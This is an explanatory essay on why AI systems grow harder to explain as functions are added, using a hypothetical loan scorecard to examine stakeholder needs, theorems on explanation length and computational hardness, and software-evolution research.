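# Why AI systems become harder to explain as they gain functions, and what explanations developers, decision makers and governance bodies need

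## Explanations, the people who need them, and how AI systems gain functions

An AI system is explainable to the extent that people can explain it accurately and those who need the explanations can understand them. Work on explainability dates back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned from hand-written rules. It returned on a much larger scale once hospitals, courts and lenders adopted models that learn their own rules from data. The research field is called explainable AI, or XAI.

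Organisations rarely leave an AI system as they first built it. They add data sources, models, rules, filters and, more recently, language models and software agents. Each addition usually does something useful, but people often complain that nobody can explain the resulting system's behaviour. Whether that loss is unavoidable depends a good deal on what counts as an explanation and who is asking for it.

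Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that people want explanations when the score developers optimise, such as accuracy, leaves out something that matters in use. One of his examples is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk of death. Fewer of those patients did die, because they received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less of the care that kept them alive, and a good accuracy score on past patients would not have revealed this problem.

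### A scorecard and the basic terms

For example, a hypothetical lender screens applications with a scorecard of six inputs, each worth some points, and a pass mark of 60 out of 100. One applicant scores 54, and the lender turns her down.

| Input | Points available | Points she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 14 |
| Debt compared with income | 20 | 6 |
| Late payments | 20 | 8 |
| Average age of accounts | 15 | 9 |
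| Accounts in good standing | 15 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 54 |

FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability. According to Lipton, the company cited interpretability as a reason for that choice.

An *explanation* is an account, given to someone for a purpose, of why a system produced an output or how it behaves in general. The lender might write to the applicant that she fell six points short and lost more points on her debts than on anything else, so that she knows what to work on. This letter is a *local explanation* because it covers one output. The points table and the pass mark together are a *global explanation* because they cover every applicant the lender could screen. The scorecard has high *explainability*, meaning that the lender can write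 the letter without error and the applicant can follow it.

*Simulatability* is how well a person can work out in advance what a model will output for a given input. A loan officer with the points table and a pencil can do this for the scorecard in a minute. Under Lipton's strict test, a person should be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. Whether a model passes depends on its size as well as its type. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails, as does a deep decision tree, and Lipton held that a compact neural network could be more transparent than either. He also noted that a person may easily follow a single case through a tree that is too large to hold in mind. A full decision tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but any one applicant meets only ten of them.

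Researchers have no agreed way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output, whereas earlier work measured how far people's estimates were from the model's answer. Some researchers now use a language model to make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) treats simulatability as how much an explanation helps such a "simulator" predict the outputs, and warns that language models can bypass the explanation. A high score from a language model may therefore be very weak evidence that the explanation was useful.

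The scorecard can be explained without a separate method. For a model with millions of parameters, people usually use a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. For instance, a lender might run a second program that writes a sentence of reasons for each refusal by a neural network. A *feature attribution* is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output, such as "debt 40 per cent, late payments 25 per cent". LIME and SHAP are two common feature attribution methods. LIME fits a small linear model that approximates the large one for cases similar to the one being explained. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

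*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the system actually computes. A letter that gave the applicant's short time in her job as the reason for the refusal would have low fidelity, because full marks there would still have left her three points below the pass mark. Low fidelity can be hard to spot. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and another explained the strategy, having learned from human players' explanations. Its explanations could sound right whether or not they described what the first model was doing. He points out that people also give misleading explanations, as when admissions officers credited "leadership" or "originality" for choices that hid racial or gender discrimination.

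### An explanation answers a question

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) treated every explanation as the answer to a question a user might ask. They identified which questions each existing method could answer, then took the list to 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. Most of their categories appear below, applied to the loan applicant's case.

| Type of question | The loan case | What can answer it |
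|---|---|---|
| How | How does the lender judge applicants in general? | The weight of each input, or a simple tree or rule list that approximates the model |
| Why | Why did this application fail? | A feature attribution for this applicant |
| Why not | Why did it not pass, when a similar one did? | A nearly identical application with the other result |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would bring approval? | The inputs that flip the result when they change |
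| How to still be this | How much could change without altering the result? | A rule that covers this case and its neighbours |
| What if | What happens if her income falls by a tenth? | A display of the output as one input varies |
| Performance | How often is the scorecard wrong, and for whom? | Test results |

The mapping came from the research literature and a check by four other experts, so it is a guide to what each method could answer in principle. Even so, it explains why attributions often disappoint. The applicant learns from an attribution that debt lowered her score by 14 points and late payments by 12. She does not learn how far her debts must fall, and she cannot undo a late payment. She needs the answer to "how to be that", which is easy to find on the scorecard. A debt ratio worth 12 points instead of 6 would bring her to exactly 60.

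A method may also answer a question for some cases and fail for others. Liao and colleagues note that a decision tree fitted to imitate a larger model can seem to answer "why" for any individual, although it may not imitate the model in certain cases. The tree can then match the model well on average but fail to match it for the person asking.

### Who is asking

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) proposed asking to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is. It distinguishes six roles, all of which are present in a loan application. The *creators* build the model and want to improve it. The *operators* are the customer-facing staff who enter the application and pass on the result, while the *executors* are the senior employees who decided what the lender does with a given score. The applicant is the *decision-subject*. Past borrowers whose records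 are in the training data are *data-subjects*, and a financial regulator or ombudsman who investigates is an *examiner*.

These people want conflicting things. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender fears, with some reason, that she will use that knowledge to game the system. Lipton observes that a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which makes her no more likely to repay. Examiners look at past decisions, so Tomsett and colleagues argue that the lender must either store each explanation or be able to regenerate exactly the one it gave at the time. They add that this could take a great deal of resources for a model that keeps updating. Regulators and auditors also tend to want formality, which may conflict with the simplicity that end users look for, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of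 AI* (2025).

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, sorted stakeholders into five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. They collected the expected benefits of explanations from more than 100 publications. Developers want to find bugs, users want a system they can work with and trust to the right degree, and affected parties and regulators want fairness. Most of these publications claim that explanations help without testing it, so the catalogue is good evidence of what people hope explanations will do but weak evidence of their actual effects.

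The same authors propose a causal chain that makes the hopes testable. A method produces information, the information improves someone's understanding, and the understanding helps that person get what they wanted. Any of the three steps can fail. They also distinguish between whether a system has a quality and whether a person can tell that it does. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on the construction industry, applies this distinction to a site manager with a tool that rates safety risks. The tool may be reliable, but the manager still needs a way to assess whether it is. Explaining an unfair scorecard doesn't make it fairer, though it may enable someone to object.

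Tomsett's and Langer's groups reasoned from scenarios and from the literature. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI systems, many of which were military. Only about half expressed an interest in receiving explanations. Those who did wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. They asked about the training data more often than about the model's inner workings, and about general behaviour more often than about single outputs, although most explanation tools deal with single outputs. Several preferred to change the inputs and see what happened. They also wanted access to people, and one described sitting next to the developer and asking "dumb questions".

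The study also weakens the case for assigning each role its own set of needs. Nearly all the interviewees held or had held more than one role, and people in different roles, such as lawyers and procurement staff, often wanted the same thing. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) had made a related criticism, that role-based schemes treat roles as fixed and confuse what people know with what they need. For example, an auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer without having the developer's training. Eighteen interviews with highly educated professionals are limited evidence, however, and they don't show what a refused applicant wants.

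Broad groups remain useful as long as nobody treats them as fixed types. A *developer* builds, changes or repairs the system. A *decision maker* acts on the system's outputs or decides whether an organisation uses it, so a loan officer and her director are both decision makers. Decision makers risk *over-reliance*, which means following the system's output when it is wrong. A *governance body* is a regulator, court, auditor or internal board that judges whether the system may be used and who answers for it. An *affected person* is someone the system helps make decisions about, and who may have a legal right to an explanation.

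### How the loan system gains functions

The scorecard is a *component*, meaning one model, rule, tool or data source. The *system* is everything that helps produce the outcome. Suppose the lender extends the system several times over some years, each time for a sensible reason.

1. The scorecard works alone, with six inputs and a pass mark.
2. Fraud losses rise, so the lender adds a second model that estimates the risk of fraud. An application must now pass both models.
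3. Staff notice bad results and write override rules by hand. One rule approves customers of more than ten years' standing who have at least 50 points; another sends every application from a newly opened branch to a human reviewer.
4. A language model reads payslips and bank statements and fills in the applicant's income and job history.
5. An agent, a program in which a language model chooses its own next step, requests further papers from applicants and keeps notes that it consults in later cases.

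The fraud model already makes it harder to give the applicant honest advice. If she clears her debts with one large transfer from a relative, her scorecard points go up, but the unusual transfer triggers the fraud model and she is refused. Each model behaves as its developers intended, and the refusal results from the two together. Behaviour that no component shows alone is called an *interaction*.

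With the document reader, the scorecard's arithmetic stays as simple as before, but the income figure that goes into it is now the output of another model, so someone may have to explain that figure too. The agent's notes make its behaviour depend on history, so two applicants with identical finances can receive different requests and perhaps different results. The agent also produces a *chain of thought*, the text that a language model writes as intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. This text is a new candidate for an explanation, though it may or may not have high fidelity. The agent's *monitorability* is how well an observer can predict or detect its behaviour from that text and from its actions.

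A person can understand every part of an AI system without understanding the whole. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that a person may be able to explain each input and calculation in a single model that is still too large to reason about as a whole. New inputs can also change the meaning of old ones. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes age or weak immunity. Similarly, adding a seventh input to the scorecard and refitting it may change what the other six mean. The professionals whom Hoffman and colleagues interviewed also asked about the wider system, including how components fit together and how the AI connects with other software.

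### Three things that "explainability declines" can mean

Some AI systems are hard to explain for reasons unrelated to gaining functions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American military research agency DARPA, lists four barriers to explanation described by the computer scientist Ed Felten. An algorithm may be secret, it may be too complex for a layperson to understand, it may rest on reasons that seem rational but produce unreasonable results, or nobody may be able to reconcile it with law or morality. A scorecard with six inputs can face all of these barriers except complexity. New functions most clearly add to complexity, and people who say that complexity has made a system less explainable may mean any of three different changes.

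A short explanation may become *less accurate*. "Applications with 60 points or more pass, and the rest fail" is true of every applicant when the lender uses only the scorecard. Adding the fraud model makes it wrong for some applicants with 60 points or more, and adding the override rules makes it wrong for some with fewer. The lender can restore accuracy by writing a longer explanation, up to the length its readers will tolerate.

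An accurate explanation may *require more computation* as a system gains functions. With the scorecard, someone can find the smallest change that would get the applicant approved by reading the points table. With two models and a set of overrides, someone has to search through combinations of changes and test each against both models and all the overrides together. With the agent, a proper test means running the whole process again, including any papers it would have requested and any notes it held that day. This computation costs money even if the resulting explanation is one short sentence.

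Or *fewer people may currently know* how the system works. For example, the analyst who wrote the rule about new branches may have left, and nobody remembers which problem it was meant to solve. The code has not changed, and an accurate explanation would be short and easy to give if anyone who knew it were still there. Some writers call it *intellectual debt* when people rely on something that works without knowing why. This kind of knowledge also goes out of date. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that explaining is never a one-off, because data, settings and systems keep changing.

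Each of these problems can occur without the others, and they call for different remedies and different evidence. Faster computers reduce the time it takes to compute an accurate explanation, but they don't help a lender whose last employee who understood the system has left. A careful handover preserves that knowledge, but a two-line letter will still be wrong about a system that takes two pages to describe. A mathematical proof can establish that no short explanation of some class of models is accurate, or that finding an accurate one takes a great deal of computation. To learn whether a lender's staff still understand their system, someone has to ask them.

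## Mathematical results on the cost of explaining combined models

Some researchers have tried to prove that complex AI systems must be hard to explain. Some of their theorems concern how long an accurate explanation has to be, and others concern how much computation it takes to find one. These two measures can give opposite results. For example, two simple models can combine into a system that one sentence describes perfectly, but finding that sentence could take a computer impractically long.

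### The length of an accurate explanation

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an AI system as a function f that turns each input into an output. An explanation is another function, g, that approximates f and is simple enough for people to read. In the loan case, f is everything the lender's software does to turn an application into a decision, and g might be the rule "60 points or more passes".

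He measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(g), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes g. A function that approves every application has a very low K, because one line of code computes it. A table of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated the function is. No general method can calculate K, but the length of any program that computes g is an upper limit on K(g).

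The *explanation error function* is the smallest error that any explanation of limited length can achieve:

ε_f(k) = the smallest error E(f, g) over all functions g with K(g) ≤ k

Rao measures the error E in two ways. *Worst-case error* is the largest disagreement between f and g on any possible input, while *average error* weights the disagreement on each input by how often that input occurs. Suppose the lender adds a fraud model that reverses the scorecard's result for one applicant in a hundred. The rule "60 points or more passes" then has an average error of 1 per cent, but its worst-case error is the maximum because the rule is wrong about at least one possible applicant.

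He proves in his *complexity gap theorem* that any explanation shorter than K(f) by more than a constant must give the wrong output for at least one input. If the explanation g matched f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f. But K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, so no shorter one can exist.

The theorem is true almost by definition, because no exact copy of a function can be shorter than the function's shortest program. The lender can't use it to estimate how often a shorter explanation will be wrong, since one wrong answer among a trillion possible inputs would satisfy it. It also doesn't imply that K(f) rises whenever a system gains a function. For example, if the lender added a faulty filter that refused everyone, "refuse everyone" would be a perfect explanation of the whole system.

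### Applicants who never apply

Rao also claims that any explanation shorter than K(f) has an average error above zero, but this appears to be false when some possible inputs never occur. The claim would matter more to a lender, who mostly cares about people who actually apply.

Suppose the lender's code contains a leftover table of a million random yes/no answers, which applies only to people who have spent more than 100 years in their current job. A description that is right for every possible input has to include the table, which takes about a million bits. An explanation that omits the table is far shorter and is never wrong about a real applicant, so its average error is zero.

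The proof mishandles inputs that never occur. Rao replaces f with a simpler function that matches it on every input that does occur. He then argues that adding corrections for the remaining inputs would give a description of f shorter than the shortest possible one. However, the corrections can take up as many bits as the simpler function saved, as they do in the lender's case, where they are the million-bit table.

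This problem goes away if every possible input sometimes occurs, but the average error may still be tiny. If one applicant in ten million had such a job record, leaving out the table would cause errors for at most that share of applicants. A system that grows by collecting special cases can become much longer to describe in full while a short explanation stays almost as accurate, if the special cases affect few applicants.

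Some functions have no short explanation that is even roughly right. Rao considers functions that give a random yes/no answer to each possible input. His argument shows that, for almost all of them, any explanation up to about 18 per cent of the length of the full table of answers is wrong at least a quarter of the time. He claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but this is too strong, because a program that stored 60 per cent of the answers and returned "no" for the rest would be wrong only about 20 per cent of the time. A loan model that predicts repayment well is not a random function, though its regularities may still take many pages to describe.

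### Explaining one case

A local explanation only has to be right about one applicant and others like her. Any global explanation also works locally, so the shortest local explanation is never longer than the shortest global one, and it is often much shorter. For example, an explanation for an applicant who joined an old branch two years ago can leave out the lender's override rules for long-standing customers and new branches, because those rules don't apply to her or anyone in a similar position.

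Rao tries to show how large the difference can be. He considers functions whose output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the inputs, and explanations that are accurate to within δ. His method needs roughly (L/δ)^d bits for a global explanation of a function with d inputs, ignoring a smaller factor. He claims a length of roughly log(Lr/δ) bits for a local explanation covering everyone within a distance r of the applicant.

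The global method divides the range of each input into steps and stores one output for every combination. With ten steps per input, six inputs give a million combinations and a seventh makes it ten million. Other methods can need far fewer entries. The lender's points table covers every combination with six rows, and a seventh input would add one row. Rao also gives a minimum error for short explanations of any such smoothly changing function, but it can hold only for the functions that are hardest to explain, because the six-row points table explains the scorecard with no error.

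Rao's local result covers less than he claims. If one unit of change moves the score by at most 2 points, everyone within one unit of an applicant with 54 points must score between 52 and 56. "People like you score about 54" is therefore a short and accurate explanation, but the applicant can't use it to improve her score. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the area into small regions and gives each a suitable score. He counts the bits needed to describe the regions but not the bits needed for the scores, so his proof only works for small neighbourhoods. The proof also covers only outputs that change gradually, such as the score. It doesn't cover the decision, which jumps from refusal to approval at the pass mark, where many applicants would most like an explanation.

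He has a more encouraging result for systems whose many inputs tend to move together. If 1,000 inputs vary in only about ten independent ways, the length of his explanation grows with an exponent of ten instead of 1,000. A new data source may therefore add little to the explanation if it mostly repeats information the system already had.

### Can regulators ask for everything?

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read, and negligible explanation error. Regulators would have to restrict the complexity of models, accept some error, or give up readability.

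In his proof, unrestricted capability means that K(f) can be arbitrarily large. He assumes that people cannot read explanations above some length, so it follows from the gap theorem that a complex enough model has no perfect explanation that people can read. He then says that the error stops being negligible as the model becomes more complex, but the bound he relies on, the smallest possible distance between a right output and a wrong one, doesn't grow with complexity. For a yes/no system, the bound means only that the explanation is wrong about at least one person. For a system whose scores go up in hundredths of a point, the bound is a hundredth of a point.

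The lender could increase the leftover table from a million entries to a billion, which would make K(f) enormous, and the short explanation would still be right about every real applicant. A random function, however, has no short explanation with a small error. Rao's argument therefore supports the weaker claim that no regulator can guarantee a short and nearly perfect explanation for every model someone might build. A particular model may have one, but someone has to measure the explanation's error to find out.

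Complexity in this sense is also a poor measure of capability. A program that played perfect chess by trying every possible continuation would fit on a few pages, although no computer could finish running it. Its K would be low, and the pages would count as a perfect explanation of its play, but nobody could use them to predict a move.

Rao suggests that provisions such as Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain contradictory demands, but the phrase he quotes from it, "sufficient transparency", doesn't require zero error. His proposal for purpose-specific rules is more useful. Each rule would specify which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable and what form the explanation may take. For a refused applicant, the relevant inputs are applications similar to her own, while an auditor looking for discrimination might need an explanation that covers everyone who applied that year.

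### Systems that write text or make images

Rao takes the model as given, so his theorems leave open whether a developer could have built an equally good model that was easier to explain. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, include the model's performance in the calculation. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that:

surprise at the right answer + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer

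All three quantities are in bits. The surprise is small when the model assigns the right answer a high probability. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the input. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision.

The inequality follows from how codes work. Someone who knows the model's probabilities from the explanation can design a code that gives likely answers short code words. The explanation and the code word together are enough to produce the right answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that produces it. For instance, if the right answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model is good enough to encode it in 300 bits, the explanation needs at least about 700 bits.

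Suzuki and Wang conclude that a good model in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful. They advise designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. In practice the inequality is much weaker than their conclusion, because an answer's complexity is never much more than the number of bits needed to write it out. A loan decision takes one bit, so the inequality places no useful limit on how short its explanation can be. For a one-page letter, the inequality never requires an explanation longer than about a page. It could require a long explanation only when the output itself is long, as with a large image.

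They acknowledge that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of a real environment. The idea that no short program can write good text is also only a hypothesis, though they find it plausible because programs wrote poor text before large language models.

### The time it takes to find an explanation

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) introduced a different standard, called computational interpretability. A type of model meets this standard if a computer can generate explanations of its decisions efficiently. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applied the standard to ensembles, which are systems in which several models vote on the output.

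They studied several kinds of explanation, including these two:

- A *sufficient reason* is a set of inputs that guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take.
- A *contrastive reason* is a set of inputs that could change the output if their values changed.

Contrastive and sufficient reasons can be very different, as they are for the applicant who scored 54. Her debt ratio alone is a contrastive reason, because full marks for it would raise her score to 68. Her smallest sufficient reason contains five of the six inputs. Raising only accounts in good standing to full marks would leave her failing with 59 points, but she would pass if any two inputs were raised to full marks.

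Computer scientists classify such problems by how quickly the work grows as the model gets larger. A problem is *polynomial-time* ("quick" in the table below) if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an *NP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. For a *coNP-complete* problem, a single counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no, but proving that it is yes may require ruling out every possible counterexample. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can mean ruling out every counterexample. *#P-complete* problems involve counting solutions, and *#P-hard* problems are at least as difficult. The claims of hardness depend on conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

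| Question about one decision | One decision tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Quick | coNP-complete | Quick | coNP-complete |
| Is there a contrastive reason of at most this size? | Quick | NP-complete | Quick | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most this size? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
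| What share of the other inputs' possible values would leave the decision unchanged? | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What exact share of responsibility does SHAP give this input? | Quick | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Combining models makes most of these questions much harder, though the last two are already hard for one linear model when they concern its yes/no decision. Dividing responsibility for the points total is easy, because SHAP can compare the applicant's points for each input with the average.

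Neural networks have no such gap. A computer can quickly merge several networks into one larger network that gives the same answers, so explaining an ensemble of networks is in the same class of difficulty as explaining a single one. However, the questions in the table are already hard for a single network. By this measure, a lender loses the most explainability when it combines models that were easy to explain separately.

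### Two simple models that nobody can pass

Bassan and colleagues show that two linear models are enough to make some of these questions hard. A reduced form of the loan system's second version shows how. Suppose the scorecard and the fraud model both look at four yes/no facts about an applicant's recent finances:

| Fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| Opened a savings account | 3 |
| Received a pay rise | 5 |
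| Cleared a debt | 7 |
| Made a large deposit | 11 |

The scorecard passes applicants whose weights add up to at least 17, since these facts suggest they can repay. The fraud model passes those whose weights add up to at most 17, since too many sudden improvements look staged. An applicant must pass both.

Each model is easy to explain on its own. An applicant with a pay rise and a cleared debt has a total of 12, so she fails the scorecard. The lender can find the smallest change that would let her pass by looking through the facts that aren't true of her and picking the one with the largest weight. A large deposit would take her to 23. The fraud model would then refuse her, but the lender can find the smallest change that would let her pass that model just as quickly.

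To pass both models, she needs a total of exactly 17. The four facts have 16 possible combinations, with these totals:

0, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 19, 21, 23, 26

None of them is 17, so the system refuses everyone, and an applicant could change nothing that would alter the decision. In Bassan and colleagues' terms, the empty set is a sufficient reason, because no fact about the applicant affects the refusal.

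With four facts, anyone can check this by hand. With 40, there are about a trillion combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 13 days. A faster method splits the facts into two groups of 20 and looks for matching totals, which requires only about a million totals for each group. But the work still grows exponentially, and with 200 facts each group would have more than 10^30 combinations.

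The *subset sum problem*, a well-known NP-complete problem, is to decide whether some of a list of numbers add up to a target. The proof by Bassan and colleagues turns any such problem into a question about two linear models. In their version, the ensemble approves if either model does, so it refuses only when the total exactly equals the target. The lender requires both models to approve, which swaps approval and refusal.

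The same example shows that the two measures of explainability can differ greatly. The combined system's best explanation is just two words, "refuse everyone", so its Kolmogorov complexity is lower than that of either model, but it is difficult to establish that this explanation is correct.

### When combined models stay manageable

The two-model problem is hard only when the weights are large. Instead of testing every combination, a computer can keep a list of the totals that applicants could reach. The list starts with 0. If the first fact has a weight of 3, the list becomes 0 and 3, and if the second has a weight of 5, it becomes 0, 3, 5 and 8. With 40 facts and whole-number weights of up to 100, the list has at most 4,001 entries, and the calculation takes about 160,000 steps. If the weights have 12 digits or more, almost every combination may have a different total, so the list can reach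 about a trillion entries.

The lender's scorecard uses small whole numbers, so a computer could answer this question about it easily. If the fraud model used different small weights, the computer would need a list of up to about 16 million pairs of totals, which is still manageable. Each further model with its own weights could make the list a few thousand times longer. So small weights help with two or three linear models but not with a large collection. Bassan and colleagues prove that the counting and SHAP questions stay hard for ensembles of linear models even when the weights are small.

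Decision trees behave differently. Each applicant reaches one endpoint, or leaf, in each tree, and these leaves together determine the ensemble's output, so a computer can check every combination of leaves. Three trees with 30 leaves each have 27,000 combinations, but ten such trees have about 590 trillion. For any fixed number of trees, most of the questions in the table can be answered in polynomial time. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. The lender could settle for a reason that stops being sufficient if any input is removed, which a computer can find in polynomial time for a fixed number of trees. A smaller sufficient reason may still exist with different inputs.

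Bassan and colleagues show that large ensembles stay hard to explain even when every model is below some fixed size. They advise developers who care about explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This advice is about computing time, but a person may well find one deep tree harder to read than several shallow ones.

### Typical systems and human readers

A hardness proof shows that no quick method can explain every ensemble, assuming the usual conjectures in complexity theory, but a particular lender's system may not be one of the hard cases. The proof for two linear models uses models constructed from a subset sum problem, whereas a lender fits its models to data and can often round the weights with little effect on its decisions. Researchers have also translated tree ensembles into logical formulas and passed them to general-purpose solvers. Someone has to run the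 solver on a given system to find out how long it takes, because worst-case theory doesn't predict this.

A lender can also look for an approximate answer by trying a few thousand random changes to an application and reporting the smallest one that leads to approval. This will often work if approvals are common among similar applications. But if the search finds nothing, the lender can only say that it found no change that would have led to approval. It would need a proof to say that no such change exists, and the difference matters to an applicant deciding whether to try again.

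None of these theorems includes a human reader. Rao uses the length of the shortest program to measure the effort of understanding a function, but a short program, such as one that plays perfect chess, can be baffling. Suzuki and Wang assume only that an explanation has to be short to be readable. They point out that a long explanation that is easy because it is repetitive must have a short version. But readers also differ in what they already know. A loan officer who has used the override rules for years needs only a reminder, while a new colleague needs the full text, yet the rules have the same Kolmogorov complexity for both.

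Computing time is also a poor guide to what people can follow. A computer might take days to establish that nobody can pass a pair of models, but an applicant would understand the result immediately. The scorecard's smallest sufficient reason takes almost no time to find, but it is a list of five of her six inputs, and she would learn very little from it about what to do next.

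## Software engineering accounts of growth and lost understanding

Software engineers have mostly studied the people who keep changing a system, whereas theorems about how hard systems are to explain treat the system as finished. The engineers' work goes back to about 1970, and much of it concerns programs without learned components. They describe how competent people can make a long series of sensible changes and end up with a program that none of them understands.

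### Lehman's laws

The computer scientist Meir Lehman began his work on software growth with a 1969 study of OS/360, an IBM operating system. Belady and Lehman called a program large if its code reflects a variety of human interests and activities. They held that no single person can grasp such a program, so an organised group has to build and maintain it.

Lehman later formulated eight "laws of software evolution" for programs that deal with a real-world activity, such as the loan system. Under the second law, from 1974, such a program becomes more complex as it evolves unless someone works to maintain or reduce its complexity.

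Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, explain that developers layer each change on top of earlier ones, which adds connections between the parts. As the system ages, new changes fit its original structure less and less well. Developers then need more time to understand the system, make the change and check that the parts they didn't change still work. By this stage, the people who designed the system may have left.

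Developers can slow this down by deleting dead code, restructuring the program and updating its documentation. This work leaves fewer people to add functions, and users notice little benefit from it at first, so managers have a reason to prioritise new functions. But neglecting the clean-up makes every later change slower and more expensive. Lehman and Ramil recommend alternating between releases that add functions and releases that mainly tidy up.

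Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, tested all eight laws on 705 releases of nine open-source programs.

| Law | Claim | Programs in which it held |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | A program must keep adapting or it becomes less satisfactory | 9 of 9 |
| Increasing complexity | Complexity rises unless someone works against it | 1 to 9, depending on the measure |
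| Self-regulation | Growth corrects itself, with occasional shrinkage | 8, by each of two measures |
| Organisational stability | The average rate of work stays constant | None |
| Conservation of familiarity | Growth per release tends to decline | None |
| Continuing growth | Functions must keep increasing to satisfy users | 9 of 9 |
| Declining quality | Quality appears to fall unless the program adapts | None, judging by defects |
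| Feedback system | Many feedback loops govern the process | 1 to 9, depending on the measure |

Lehman's laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for every program studied, but the test was weak. The researchers chose programs that people still maintained and confirmed that developers kept changing and enlarging them. They couldn't check Lehman's further claim that users would otherwise have become dissatisfied.

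Whether the programs became more complex depends on the measure used. The amount of branching in the code and the amount of data that modules share rose in all nine programs, but the average number of calls per function rose in only two. When Neamtiu and colleagues divided the amounts of branching and data sharing by the number of possible pairs of modules, branching rose in three programs and data sharing in one.

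Dividing by the number of possible pairs makes a large difference. Samba, a program that helps Windows and Unix computers work together, grew from 2 modules to 479, so its possible pairs increased from 1 to 114,481. Its modules could gain thousands of connections while the number of connections per possible pair fell. Most of the nine programs therefore don't seem to have become more tangled for their size, but a developer still had more to check when tracing everything a change might affect.

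The second law is also hard to refute, because when a program's complexity falls, someone may have done the work needed to reduce it. Neamtiu and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that programmers rarely set out to reduce complexity and that most reductions were by-products of large redesigns.

### Counting interactions

Lehman and Ramil point out that the number of potential connections in a system grows with the square of the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs. If each part can be on or off, the system has 2ⁿ combinations of states.

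| Version of the loan system | Components | Pairs | On/off combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Adds the fraud model | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Adds the override rules | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Adds the document reader | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Adds the agent | 5 | 10 | 32 |

In 26 of the 32 combinations, at least two components work together. Developers who tested each component alone would have covered none of these. A sixth component would add five more pairs and double the number of combinations to 64. According to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021), Apollo, the self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, combines 18 learned models. Eighteen models have 153 possible pairs and 262,144 possible combinations.

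Most potential interactions between components never matter, but someone has to examine each pair to find out whether it does. For instance, the fraud model might refuse a long-standing customer. The employee who wrote the override rule for such customers was thinking about the scorecard and never decided whether the rule should still approve her. Anyone explaining the system needs to know whether it does, but neither component's description includes the answer. The same customer might apply at a newly opened branch, where another rule sends every application to a human reviewer. Her result then depends on which rule the software applies first.

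Telephone engineers encountered this difficulty in the early 1990s and called it the feature interaction problem. Call forwarding and call waiting each work alone, but both are designed to handle a call that arrives when the line is busy. Kästner and colleagues give a similar example from blogging software. One plugin replaces a weather tag with a forecast, and another turns certain punctuation into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it can destroy the weather tag.

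Developers can find some interactions by reading the code. *On the Relation of External and Internal Feature Interactions* (2017) describes these as internal, as when one feature calls another, and contrasts them with external interactions, which people detect from the system's behaviour. Developers reading the code for the applicant refused after a relative's money cleared her debts would learn at most that both models use her bank records. To foresee the refusal, they would also need to know how people in debt tend to get money.

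### Knowledge that leaves with people

In *Software aging* (1994), Parnas argued that programs age like people, and that developers can limit the damage but not prevent it. One cause is that people who don't understand the original design make changes that conflict with it. Anyone trying to understand the program must then know both the original rules and the exceptions. After many such changes, the original designers no longer understand the program, and the people who made the changes never understood it.

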